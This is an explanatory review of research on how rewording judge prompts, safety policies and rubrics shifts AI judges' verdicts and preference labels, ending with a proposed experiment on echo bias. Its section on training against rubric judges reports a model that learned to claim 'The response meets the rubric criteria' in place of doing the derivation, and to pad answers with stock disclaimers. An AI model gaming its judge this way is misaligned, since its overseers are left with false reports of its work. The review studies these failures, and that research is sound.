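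One of its factuality instructions also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no" by asking whether a response contained errors. A judge that rated a response accurate therefore had to answer "no" to this instruction and "yes" to the others. The scoring counted these consistent answers as a disagreement, which inflated the apparent effect of wording for every judge.

The first version tested only three judges, all from Anthropic, and reported that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, the two matter about equally. The first version also reported no meaningful effect on factuality, which now has the second-largest loss.

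The rebuilt benchmark had faults of its own before its release. In one draft, the pair of instructions attached to an item revealed the correct answer. The researchers found this by checking how well a program with no understanding of the texts could score.

### What the JudgeSense figures leave open

The loss of agreement has no direction, so finding a systematic shift would require sorting the flips by feature. Others could do this because Bellibatlu and colleagues released all the judges' answers, but the preference task is small for this purpose. A 4.5% loss on 130 pairs is about 6 excess flips per judge, and detecting a 60/40 split takes 194 flips. Pooling 20 judges would give about 117 excess flips, all on the same 130 pairs.

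The design also can't show which wording caused a change. Five instructions form ten pairs, and each preference item uses only one pair, so each pair covers about 13 items. If judges reacted differently to "stronger" and "better", the effect would be hard to distinguish from differences between the items.

The instructions are also much more general than constitutional principles. "Which response is better" leaves the judge to decide what makes a response good, while "Choose the response that least invades privacy" names a specific quality. A specific principle might reduce flips because it leaves less room for interpretation, or increase them because it gives the labeler distinctive words to react to. The JudgeSense results can't show which is the case.

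Finally, no one has yet independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried a check with language models, which all rated the wordings as equivalent, but they disregarded the result as circular because those models had consulted the program that generated the pairs. The researchers printed all 40 pairs so that readers can compare the wordings. If some pairs differ in meaning, the effect of wording alone is smaller than the table suggests.

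In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had a language model write four paraphrases of each judging instruction, and three annotators rated whether each pair of wordings asked for the same evaluation. The average rating was 76 out of 100. They then gave the reworded instructions to ten hired annotators and five AI judges, and measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance.

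The AI judges' agreement (kappa) was 0.89 when they received identical prompts. Across different wordings, it fell to 0.40 in one reported average and 0.24 in another. Human annotators' agreement was 0.80 with the reworded instructions. Because rewording affected people much less, differences in meaning probably don't explain most of the judges' disagreement.

These judges gave ratings and yes-or-no verdicts, however, so a threshold shift could explain much of the drop. One instruction asks whether a response is "understandable", and its paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A judge could reasonably read the second as a higher standard, but that would matter much less if the judge were comparing two responses.

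A language model's scores for how similar the wordings were in meaning also didn't predict how well the judges agreed. A developer therefore can't rely on a high similarity score to show that a paraphrase won't change the labels.

### Other studies of choices between two responses

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found a much larger effect on choices between two responses. He asked two OpenAI models to compare responses to ten questions, 20 times under each of two instructions, and recorded which response won most often under each. The winner changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question (25%).

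Several features of the experiment help explain the difference from JudgeSense. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both responses were good, so many were close to ties. In a larger set of 29 such pairs, the judges departed from their own majority choice in 13.6% of reruns at temperature one. On near-ties, even 20 runs can produce a different winner by chance, and he didn't subtract a baseline for such chance changes. The second instruction also added step-by-step directions, so it was more than a paraphrase. With only 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, even if the cases were independent.

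The result still suggests that the flip rate depends heavily on how close the two responses are. In JudgeSense, the human voters were unanimous on about three quarters of the preference pairs, so most pairs had a clear winner. Training pairs often come from a single chatbot and may be more alike, so the excess flip rate in real training data could be higher than 4.5%.

*Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges on two datasets used to train and evaluate chatbots, one of summaries and one of helpful responses. It separated the judges' inconsistency across reruns from their reliability and reported a "significant impact" of the prompt template. However, the templates were deliberately diverse, so the result reflects larger changes than paraphrasing.

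### Rewording the principles themselves

No known study has paraphrased a constitution's principles and counted the excess flips in the resulting preference labels. The closest is *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), which examined written criteria that judges can reuse across many prompts. One set of criteria came from Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that takes people's choices between responses and derives a short list of principles that could explain those choices.

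Rewording a principle can considerably change how a judge ranks responses. Roy and colleagues paraphrased the criteria and compared a judge's scores under the original and new wordings. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both wordings put the responses in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.54 for the Inverse Constitutional AI principles and ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across the sets of criteria from other methods.

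It is unclear how much of that change comes from wording. With the Inverse Constitutional AI principles, the judge's preferred response changed in 37.8% of reruns with identical text, and the correlations aren't corrected for this noise. The correlations also can't be converted into a number of flipped labels, because they describe the order of many scores rather than the choice within each pair.

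*C3AI* (2025) reports that principles with positive, action-oriented wording matched human preferences better than other principles did. This suggests that wording affects the labels, but the principles also differed in content.

A low flip rate could also mean that the labeler's choices depend little on the principle. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations while keeping the responses the same. The judge's verdict reversed as it should have in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. A labeler like this would look stable under paraphrases because it mostly keeps its verdict even when the criterion's meaning changes. A developer can check for this by reversing a principle, for example to "Choose the response that most invades privacy", and counting how many choices reverse.

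## Do the changes lean in one direction?

Some rewordings push verdicts in one direction, usually by making an AI judge stricter or more lenient. The best evidence concerns judges that label a single response, or a single record of an AI system's actions, as safe or unsafe. Preference labels may lean much less, because the judge chooses between two responses and a uniform change in strictness affects both equally. No known study has grouped the preference labels that flipped by the features of the responses.

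### Rewriting a safety policy

Weng and colleagues gave AI judges a policy that listed six kinds of violation, such as facilitating fraud and sharing user data without authorization. A language model that didn't serve as a judge rewrote the policy in five ways for each record. Three of the rewrites should have left every verdict unchanged. Applied to the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization", they worked like this:

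- Syntax: "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified."
- Synonyms: "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent."
- Moved exception: the clause begins by saying that sharing is acceptable with verified authorization, then calls sharing without it a violation.

Three annotators compared these rewrites with the original on six points: how binding the wording was, which behaviors it covered, which exceptions applied, who had to justify an action, what the verdict should be when the evidence was unclear, and how serious a risk had to be to count. A rewrite passed only if all three found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed too.

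This check is stricter than the automatic ones in JudgeSense, but it may still miss differences. In the synonym example, "consent" is arguably narrower than "authorization", because a manager can authorize the release of a file without the consent of the person it describes.

The table shows excess flips in percentage points.

| Judge | Syntax | Synonyms | Moved exception | All three | Disagreement between identical runs |
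|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 6.3% |

Moving the exception had the largest effect on DeepSeek, at 9.1 points, although the 95% interval runs from 3.2 to 14.6. Weng and colleagues call exception placement the "universal weakness", but changes in syntax had a larger effect on Gemini. Gemini also returned many answers that the program couldn't parse, and counting each of those as a flip would raise its pooled rate from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

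GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale model in the study, had no excess flips. Its figures are negative because the rewrites flipped slightly fewer verdicts than identical reruns did, probably by chance. Results from one such model aren't enough to conclude that more capable judges are generally more stable.

The figures also depend on the policy. Under a second policy with a different structure, the pooled rate for GPT-5.4-mini rose from 1.1 to 6.1 points, and the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 3.6 to 0.5. A developer therefore can't assume that a labeler that is stable under one policy will be stable under another. In a later repeat of the original experiment, Gemini's rate was 3.2 points instead of 7.6, possibly because Google had updated the model.

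### Which records flipped

Rewording flipped verdicts on clear records almost as often as on ambiguous ones. Weng and colleagues counted a record as clear if its human labels were the same under a strict and a lenient standard. For GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, the excess was 2.7 to 3.7 points on clear records and 3.3 to 4.0 on ambiguous ones. This suggests that rewording affects more than close calls, although a record that is clear to people may still be a close call for a judge.

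The researchers also report that, under certified rewrites, 18% to 43% of the four smaller judges' flips fell on clear records. They treat these flips as measurement failures, but the share includes decoding noise. The share was 31% even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no excess flips from certified rewrites.

The share also depends on the mix of records and rewrites. Two thirds of the DeepSeek judge's records with clarity labels were clear, and three of the five rewrites were certified. If its flips had been spread evenly, 40% would have fallen on clear records under certified rewrites, close to the 43% observed. The figure is better evidence that clear records had little protection from flips than that wording caused that many errors.

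Different judges mostly flipped on different records. For any two of the four smaller judges, fewer than 20% of the records that flipped for at least one of them flipped for both, and for two of the pairs this overlap was below 5%. Some low overlap is expected, since two judges that each flipped on a random 15% of records would overlap by only about 8%. But if one feature of the records drove the flips in every judge, the overlap should be larger.

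Each judge could still have its own lean. Claude Haiku 4.5's excess flips were mostly on privacy and operational risks, while DeepSeek V3.2's were mostly on unauthorized access. This pattern is tentative because some of these categories contained as few as 15 records, but it suggests that a developer who finds a lean in one labeler should test any other labeler before assuming it shares that lean.

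### Which way the verdicts moved

Weng and colleagues report the direction of flips for two small edits. One was the rewrite that describes safe behavior first. They classed it as only near-equivalent to the original because it can change the policy's meaning. With this rewrite, flips leaned toward "safe" in GPT-5.4-mini (p = 0.003), DeepSeek V3.2 (p = 0.039) and Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.049). The last two results would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four judges.

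The starting mix of verdicts may also have contributed to the lean. Human labelers had marked 325 of the 500 records unsafe, and if the judges' verdicts were similarly lopsided, even random flips would go toward "safe" more often. The researchers compared the flips with an even split, but the direction of flips between identical runs would be a fairer baseline.

The other edit added a version number, a review date and similar notes to the policy without changing what it required. Most flips still went toward "unsafe". Each judge labeled 200 records.

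| Judge | Flips to "unsafe" | Flips to "safe" | Net lean toward "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 16 | 5 | 5.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 1 | 4.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 | 0.5 points |

The counts are small, but 35 of the 43 flips went toward "unsafe", and all four judges leaned that way. A surplus of "unsafe" verdicts at the start can't explain this, because random flips would then go mostly toward "safe". The researchers suggest that the notes made the policy look more formal and therefore stricter. The edit adds text without rewording anything, so it isn't a paraphrase, but it shows that a change that doesn't affect the rules can still move verdicts in one direction.

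DeepSeek V3.2's labels flipped on 5% of records after the notes were added, the same rate as between identical runs. Its excess flip rate was therefore zero, but nine of its ten flips went in the same direction. A developer who looked only at excess flips would have missed this lean.

Weng and colleagues don't report the direction of the flips for the three certified rewrites. They do say that GPT-5.4-mini's share of "unsafe" verdicts differed between wordings only by about as much as decoding noise would produce, so this judge's flips probably didn't lean strongly in one direction.

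In the individual cases reported, verdicts changed in both directions. After the synonym rewrite, which replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", DeepSeek V3.2 changed its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" on an agent that had republished a copyrighted health article. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from "unsafe" to "safe" on an agent that had tried to scrape a competitor's prices.

Moving the exception also produced flips in both directions. DeepSeek's verdict on the health article again changed to "unsafe". In another case, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, and a judge changed its verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", which probably corrected an error. The researchers released the raw responses, so others could count the flips in each direction for all the certified rewrites.

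### Twelve ways to ask whether a response is harmful

HarmBench is a set of 400 requests for harmful content, which researchers use to measure how often chatbots comply. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response to each request from six chatbots. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed the responses under 12 prompts, which produced 28,812 judgments.

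All 12 prompts defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that enables the requested behavior. Half told the judge to examine a response claim by claim, and half asked for one overall assessment. Within each half, some prompts cast the judge as an expert and others used neutral language. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of these four types of prompt.

The measured harmful rate for the chatbot DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Zhang didn't rerun any prompt to measure decoding noise, but noise probably doesn't explain a gap this large. If 10% of the 400 verdicts flipped at random, with both directions equally likely, the harmful rate would usually change by no more than about 3 points.

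Most of the variation came from surface wording. For each chatbot, Zhang found the largest difference between wordings of the same type of prompt. This difference averaged 10.8 points across the six chatbots, compared with 13.4 points when all 12 prompts were included. It was 20.1 points for DeepSeek V3 and 2.1 for GPT-4.1. Because these are maximums, a typical rewording would change the rate by less. Zhang describes the wordings as semantically equivalent but doesn't report having anyone check them.

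#### Why was the third wording the strictest?

Averaging the published rates over the six chatbots shows an odd pattern:

| Type of prompt | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert | 6.6% | 5.7% | 15.8% |
| Claim by claim, neutral | 10.2% | 8.9% | 17.2% |
| Overall, expert | 12.9% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Overall, neutral | 14.5% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The third wording gave the highest average rate for every type of prompt. In the 24 comparisons that looked at each chatbot separately, it was strictest in 21, tied for strictest in two and more lenient in one.

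The four third wordings have little in common. The two expert versions call the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", and Zhang suggests that phrases like this made it stricter, but the neutral versions contain no such phrase. One neutral version reads "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric." All four third wordings include "harmful content", but so do all four first wordings, and the judge was more lenient with those.

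The cause may be in another part of the prompts. Each prompt had a system prompt with general instructions and a user message with the request and the response. The paper prints the system prompts but only describes the user messages. If the third versions shared some phrasing in their user messages, that could have made them all stricter.

It could also be a coincidence. If each of the three wordings were equally likely to be the strictest, the same-numbered wording would be the strictest for all four types of prompt about one time in 27. Either way, a developer probably couldn't have identified the strict prompts by reading them.

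A strict wording can also make the judge that uses it look strict. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the prompts among three judges and gave all the third wordings to GLM-5. Its average harmful rate was 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2, which used the first and second wordings. Zhang acknowledges that this design mixes the effects of the judge and the prompt. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 17% with the third wordings, so GLM-5 was probably no stricter than Claude.

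The results show that the wordings lean relative to one another, but without human labels, the experiment can't show which wording is closest to the intended standard. The third wordings may exaggerate harm, or the others may miss it. A developer who wants to remove a bias needs to know which is the case.

#### Copyright accounts for most of the difference

For requests about copyrighted material, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. The next most sensitive category was misinformation, at 5.4 points. The rate for harassment didn't vary because the judge never found a harmful response in that category.

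Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so a swing of 39.6 points there moves the overall harmful rate by about 10 points. The average rate over all six chatbots ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a difference of about 12 points, so copyright accounts for most of that difference. This estimate is rough because the published figures don't fully agree. The category averages imply an overall harmful rate of about 9%, while the rates for the 12 prompts average about 12%.

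Zhang suggests that copyright responses are more open to interpretation, for example when a chatbot paraphrases a protected text. The definition of harm may add to the problem, because "specific, actionable information" fits instructions for making a weapon, but it is less clear how it applies to a few lines from a novel.

### Reversing a rating scale

The numbers on a rating scale can also cause a change in direction. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale without changing the criteria, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They converted the new scores back to the old scale and compared them with the originals. They also reran the original version to measure how often each judge repeated its score.

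Reversal lowered agreement below the rerun baseline in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 percentage points in 30. For example, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores for a set of summaries when nothing changed, but only 80.8% after the reversal.

Kim and colleagues don't report whether the converted scores went up or down. If a judge tends to give high numbers whatever they mean, reversing the scale would lower all its converted scores, which is a threshold shift. That would usually leave the ranking of the graded systems unchanged. But GPT-4o mini's two rankings on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.29, even though it repeated 94% of its individual scores there. This suggests that the reversal did more than change the judge's strictness, although systems with close averages can easily trade places.

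Averaging scores from the two directions would remove the bias completely only if the errors were equal and opposite. The researchers compared this with averaging two runs in the same direction, for each pairing of four judges and five benchmarks. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both same-direction averages in any of the 20 pairings, so there is little sign that the errors cancel completely.

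In this study, the judges scored every response separately, even on benchmarks for choosing the better of two responses. The labeler in Bai et al. chooses between (A) and (B) without giving a score, so a reversed scale wouldn't affect it directly.

### What would remain in preference labels

The judges in the policy and HarmBench experiments also gave each response a separate verdict. Part of the lean in those results would disappear if the same judges compared two responses instead, but the copyright result shows how hard it is to tell how much.

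Suppose a judge rates harm from 0 to 10, and gives 9 to weapon instructions, 5 to a close paraphrase of a novel and 1 to a refusal. If a stricter wording lowers the cutoff for "harmful" from 6 to 4, only the verdict on the paraphrase changes, from not harmful to harmful. The results would show a large shift on copyright and none elsewhere. But the three ratings haven't changed, so any comparison between them would have the same outcome.

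Alternatively, the new wording might raise the rating of the paraphrase from 5 to 7 and leave the cutoff at 6. The verdicts would change in the same way, but the paraphrase would look worse in comparisons. Graded ratings or direct comparisons could distinguish these two explanations, but the harmful rates alone can't.

Even when a paraphrase makes ratings stricter on one topic, the effect may cancel, because both responses in a preference pair answer the same request. Suppose a user asks what a song is about, and only Response A quotes the lyrics. If every response about copyrighted material loses a point under the new wording, both ratings fall equally. A further deduction for quoting would lower only Response A's rating, and it would favor the response without quotes in every similar pair.

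Most of the rewordings in Zhang's experiment look like changes in general strictness. Such a change should move every chatbot's harmful rate in the same direction, and the rates nearly always rose from the first wording to the third. The one exception was under the neutral claim-by-claim prompts, where MiniMax M2's rate fell from 4.2% to 2.1% while the other five chatbots' rates rose. That drop is about eight responses out of 400, which could be chance.

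The larger change, from claim-by-claim to overall assessment, did move chatbots' harmful rates in opposite directions. With the expert prompts, it raised DeepSeek V3's average rate from 20.6% to 29.8% and lowered MiniMax M2's from 2.4% to 0.4%. A uniform change in strictness would have moved both rates the same way, so the new instructions must have made the judge stricter on some kinds of response and more lenient on others. But they also changed the judge's procedure, so they weren't paraphrases.

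Comparisons can also be biased. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant) tested 11 AI judges and found that features such as apologetic or verbose phrasing can distort their verdicts on which source of content is safer. The paper studied changes to the responses, so it doesn't show that rewording an instruction creates such a bias. But if one wording of a principle made a labeler favor apologies more than another wording did, the difference would remain in the preference labels, because often only one response in a pair apologizes.

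## Do AI labelers favor responses that repeat the principle's words?

No known study has tested whether paraphrasing a principle makes an AI labeler favor responses that contain the new words. Studies of related tasks suggest that some judges give credit for matching words. There is stronger evidence of a different bias, in which some judges give a response credit for merely claiming to meet a criterion.

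Responses that meet a criterion often contain its words. For example, a response that "mentions side effects" will usually include the phrase "side effects". An AI labeler could therefore treat shared words as a sign of compliance instead of checking whether the response meets the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* cites earlier research in which language models relied on surface word cues instead of meaning. If labelers do this with principles, rewording a principle will shift labels toward responses that use the new words.

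### Sharing words, claiming to comply and complying

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to remove a wasp nest near the back door. Two responses give the same advice, which is to spray the nest at dusk from several feet away. Response A opens with "This advice avoids harm." Response B has no such opening, but it ends the instruction about distance with "so that you don't get hurt". The developer is considering two wordings of one principle:

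- Wording 1: "Choose the response that does the least harm."
- Wording 2: "Choose the response that is least likely to hurt anyone."

The two responses are equally safe, so a perfect labeler would give each a probability of 0.50 under either wording. Suppose the labeler instead adds 0.3 for each shared word, as in the earlier example about Anna's privacy. Response A shares "harm" with Wording 1, which raises its probability to 0.57. Response B shares "hurt" with Wording 2, which lowers Response A's probability to 0.43, so the labeler chooses Response B.

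A labeler that instead gave credit for claiming to follow the principle would choose Response A under both wordings, because "This advice avoids harm" is a claim to satisfy either one.

| What the labeler rewards | Choice under Wording 1 | Choice under Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Response A | Response B |
| A claim to comply | Response A | Response A |
| Compliance | No preference | No preference |

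Only the labeler that rewards shared words changes its choice when the principle's wording changes. Rewarding claims of safety is also a bias, and a reward model could learn it, but a developer couldn't detect it by paraphrasing the principle. Real responses often combine shared words, claims of safety and safe advice. A response that begins "To avoid harm, stand well back" repeats a word from the principle, hints that it is safe and gives safe advice, so an experiment has to vary the three separately.

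### Query words in search results

The closest tests come from research on search engines, where a model judges whether a passage is relevant to a query. The query has roughly the same role as a principle. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), irrelevant passages that the models accepted contained a higher share of the query's words than those they rejected, and relevant passages they rejected contained a lower share than those they accepted. This held for every model tested. It is only a correlation, because a passage that shares many words with a query is often about nearly the same topic and may be harder to judge for other reasons.

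Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, avoided this problem by editing the passages. They took passages that both human assessors and the AI judge had marked irrelevant, and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used three different sentences:

- One answered the query without using its words, by describing how "orange cyprinids" increase in size.
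- One used the words without answering, by presenting "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping.
- One was the query itself.

The second sentence contains the query's words but nothing useful to the person searching, so it separates sharing words from complying. Yu and colleagues conclude from controlled experiments that relevance judgments can be "highly sensitive" to surface word cues and passage length.

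In a separate test, the judges rated many low-relevance passages higher when the passages were lengthened without changing their meaning. An added sentence could therefore raise a passage's rating partly by making it longer. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because each of the three added sentences contained the query's words, an answer, or both. The judges were also small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger labelers may be harder to mislead.

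*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that the presence of query words didn't explain well why Llama 3.1 8B accepted irrelevant documents. But the model accepted so many of them that its results were worse than random. A judge that accepts nearly everything can show only a slight preference for documents with matching words, so the finding may not apply to more selective judges.

It is also unclear how well evidence from search applies to principles. The word "goldfish" in a passage is good evidence that the passage is about goldfish, but the word "harm" in a response is weak evidence that the response is harmless. A labeler might therefore favor matching words in search but not when applying a principle.

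Comparing two responses removes a threshold shift, but it wouldn't remove this bias, if the bias does apply, because a shared word usually appears in only one of the responses. Yu and colleagues also had their judges compare passages of different quality. The judges chose the worse passage in both orders in only 4% to 10% of pairs, but in another 24% to 45%, their choice depended on which passage came first. Even a small preference for shared words could settle the choice in those pairs.

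### Synonyms in graded answers

Researchers can also test for word matching by replacing a response's words with synonyms. A judge that relies on shared words should then reject some correct answers. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) replaced words in students' short science answers this way and left the grading instructions unchanged. Qwen 2.5 72B graded each answer against a reference answer. Synonyms reduced its accuracy more than any other edit, including typing errors and simulated scanning errors.

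However, the software that chose the synonyms sometimes changed the meaning. In one case, it turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", and the judge was right to reject the new answer. In another, the new answer was barely grammatical. Paraphrasing the answers should also remove many shared words, but it had almost no effect on accuracy or slightly improved it. A judge that depended heavily on matching words should have done worse on the paraphrases too, so these results are evidence against a strong echo bias in this judge.

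When Weng and colleagues rewrote the safety policy, synonym changes caused fewer excess flips than syntax changes did for all five judges. This is also evidence against a strong echo bias, which should have produced the opposite pattern because syntax changes keep most of the policy's words.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reworded the rubric, the written list of criteria that a judge applies. After rewording, methods that relied directly on the rubric's text tended to give less stable scores than a method that first converted the rubric into a fixed specification and later adjusted the scores. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics. Echo bias could contribute to this instability, but so could other reactions to the new wording. To tell which, the researchers would have to check whether scores rose for responses that contained the new words.

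*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an automated scoring system based on a language model. Adding certain formulaic phrases to responses raised their scores by a standardized effect of 0.16, which the paper describes as very small. Adding meaningless text didn't raise scores. The researchers thought the phrases worked because they added new and meaningful information, so the gain may not have come from the wording alone.

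### Models that learn to claim compliance

Training is a harsher test, because a chatbot that learns from a judge's scores tends to learn to produce whatever the judge rewards. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on science questions, each with its own rubric. Qwen3-32B judged whether each response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

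In the baseline method, the model first learned from example answers written by a larger model, which had access to the rubric and was told to maximize the score. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the smaller model increasingly described a good answer instead of writing one. In one response to a task that required a derivation from statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete without providing one, and added "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response full marks, but gave only 0.648 to a response from another training method that included actual formulas.

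After 600 training steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the baseline model's responses. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to ignore claims of correctness and quote supporting text, the average score across all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other training method had the model match a larger model's word probabilities before reinforcement learning. With that method, the search flagged 1.7% of responses and the average score barely changed.

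In a second baseline run, the larger model was not instructed to maximize the score. The trained model learned to write outlines, with lines such as "Discuss the performance implications" in place of a discussion. Regrading reduced the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Such outlines may repeat the rubric's words because both list what an answer should contain.

These results show that a judge can reward claims and promises, but they don't show how much the rubric's exact words mattered. In a separate grading prompt, Wang and colleagues listed unsupported claims and copied criterion language as separate tricks, but they don't report how often each occurred. The trained model also answered without access to the rubric, which differed for every question, so it had no fixed vocabulary to learn. A constitution, by contrast, applies the same principles to many prompts. If the labeler favored responses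 containing the word "harm", the chatbot could learn to use that word everywhere, since reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference.

Deng and colleagues found that bare claims usually fail. When they replaced 1,000 student answers with a passage that called itself well organized and asked for a high score, the judge rejected about 95% of these replacements. That judge hadn't been used as a training target, whereas reinforcement learning gave the model in Wang and colleagues' experiment many chances to find claims that its judge would accept.

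A stock phrase sometimes does satisfy a criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a health rubric with a criterion that the response "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider". A chatbot can meet it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer. In this case, a rubric-based judge preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original chatbot on 78.4%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this hacking the rubric rather than the judge. The judge applied the criterion correctly, but the criterion was flawed because a disclaimer could satisfy it.

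*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that rubrics make judges more accurate on ordinary samples but less accurate on adversarial ones, possibly because an explicit criterion gives judges something superficial to match. Surface style can also change the verdicts of some safety judges, although *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that it barely affects most judges.

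Some developers tell judges not to score by matching words. A grading prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) includes "Score CONCEPTS, not exact terms", and one in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) includes "semantic evidence, not keyword overlap". These instructions show that the developers worried about word matching, but not that judges were doing it or that the instructions prevent it.

### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

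*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found that reversing a criterion's meaning seldom reversed the verdict. Its main experiment used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Four chatbots responded to the conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each response met each criterion. The researchers then trained a small language model, called a probe, to predict the verdict from the criterion's text alone.

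The probe's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, depending on the chatbot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on passes and the accuracy on failures, so always guessing the more common verdict would score 0.50. The probe also did better than chance on criteria for research questions outside medicine.

The researchers argue that the signal lies in the overall meaning of the criteria, "rather than being reducible to keyword artifacts". However, in their appendix, a simpler program that used only word frequencies also beat the baseline, so individual words carry at least part of the signal. The words "not", "fails" and "pass" appeared more often in criteria that the judge marked as unmet, and those criteria were longer on average.

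Even so, the probe can't reveal echo bias, because it was given no responses and so couldn't compare their words with the criterion's. Some of its success may come from recognizing which criteria are hard to meet. Most responses will fail a criterion that requires an obscure detail, and a probe could learn this pattern even if all the judge's labels were correct.

The researchers acknowledge the problem of difficulty and tested the judge more directly by changing the responses. For each of 493 criteria, another language model wrote one response that was meant to satisfy the criterion and one that was meant to violate it. A good judge would pass the first and fail the second. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 186 pairs (37.7%), gave both responses the same verdict for 219, and failed the first and passed the second for 88.

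Shared words could explain some of these errors. A response written to violate "recommends seeing a doctor" might say "You don't need to see a doctor", which repeats most of the criterion. Nobody has reported how many such responses the judge passed. Counting the criterion's words in the 88 reversed pairs would be a quick first check for echo bias. However, the language model that wrote the responses may also have made some errors.

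The probe's signal would also matter less when a labeler compares two responses, because the labeler judges both by the same criterion and any effect of the criterion's text alone cancels out.

### An experiment that could isolate echo bias

The search experiments changed the passages but kept each query's wording. Weng and colleagues changed the policy's wording but kept the records. To isolate echo bias, researchers need to change both in one experiment:

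1. They write two wordings of a principle, such as the "harm" and "hurt" wordings above, and have people confirm that both favor the same responses.
2. For each prompt, they edit one response into two versions with the same advice and length. Version 1 contains "harm" where Version 2 contains "hurt", and neither comments on its own quality.
3. The labeler compares the two versions under each wording and in both orders.

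Let b be the extra log-odds that the labeler gives for each shared word, and k the number of words that each version shares with its matching wording. Let q stand for any other reason to prefer Version 1, for example that "harm" sounds more formal. Leaving out noise, the log-odds for Version 1 are:

under Wording 1: L₁ = q + b × k

under Wording 2: L₂ = q − b × k

L₁ − L₂ = 2 × b × k

Subtracting removes q, so a general preference for one version can't be mistaken for echo bias. Suppose the labeler's average log-odds for Version 1 are 0.5 under Wording 1 and −0.1 under Wording 2. The difference is 0.6, so the shared words contribute 0.3 and the general preference contributes 0.2. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, because the effect of a response's vocabulary depends on the wording of the principle.

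An interaction could still come from a difference in meaning. "Hurt" suggests injury to people, while "harm" also covers damage to property, and a careful labeler might respond to that. To check, the researchers could add a third version that uses "injured", which appears in neither wording. If Wording 2 helped this version as much as the one with "hurt", the labeler would be responding to the meaning rather than the word.

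The researchers also need to test separately whether labelers reward responses for claiming to be harmless. They could add "This advice avoids harm" to some responses and "This advice won't hurt anyone" to others. A labeler that rewards such claims would favor both over a response without one, whichever wording of the principle it saw. A labeler with echo bias would favor a claim more when it used the principle's own word.

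The researchers could also make the version with matching words slightly worse, for example by advising the user to spray at noon, when more wasps are active. If the labeler still chose it, the bias would be strong enough to outweigh a difference in safety. Repeating this with larger and smaller flaws would show how large a flaw the matching words can outweigh.

The basic experiment would be cheap. Suppose the shared words add 0.1 to the log-odds, so that the expected difference is 0.2, and suppose the difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need:

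prompts needed = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 1 / 0.2]² = 196

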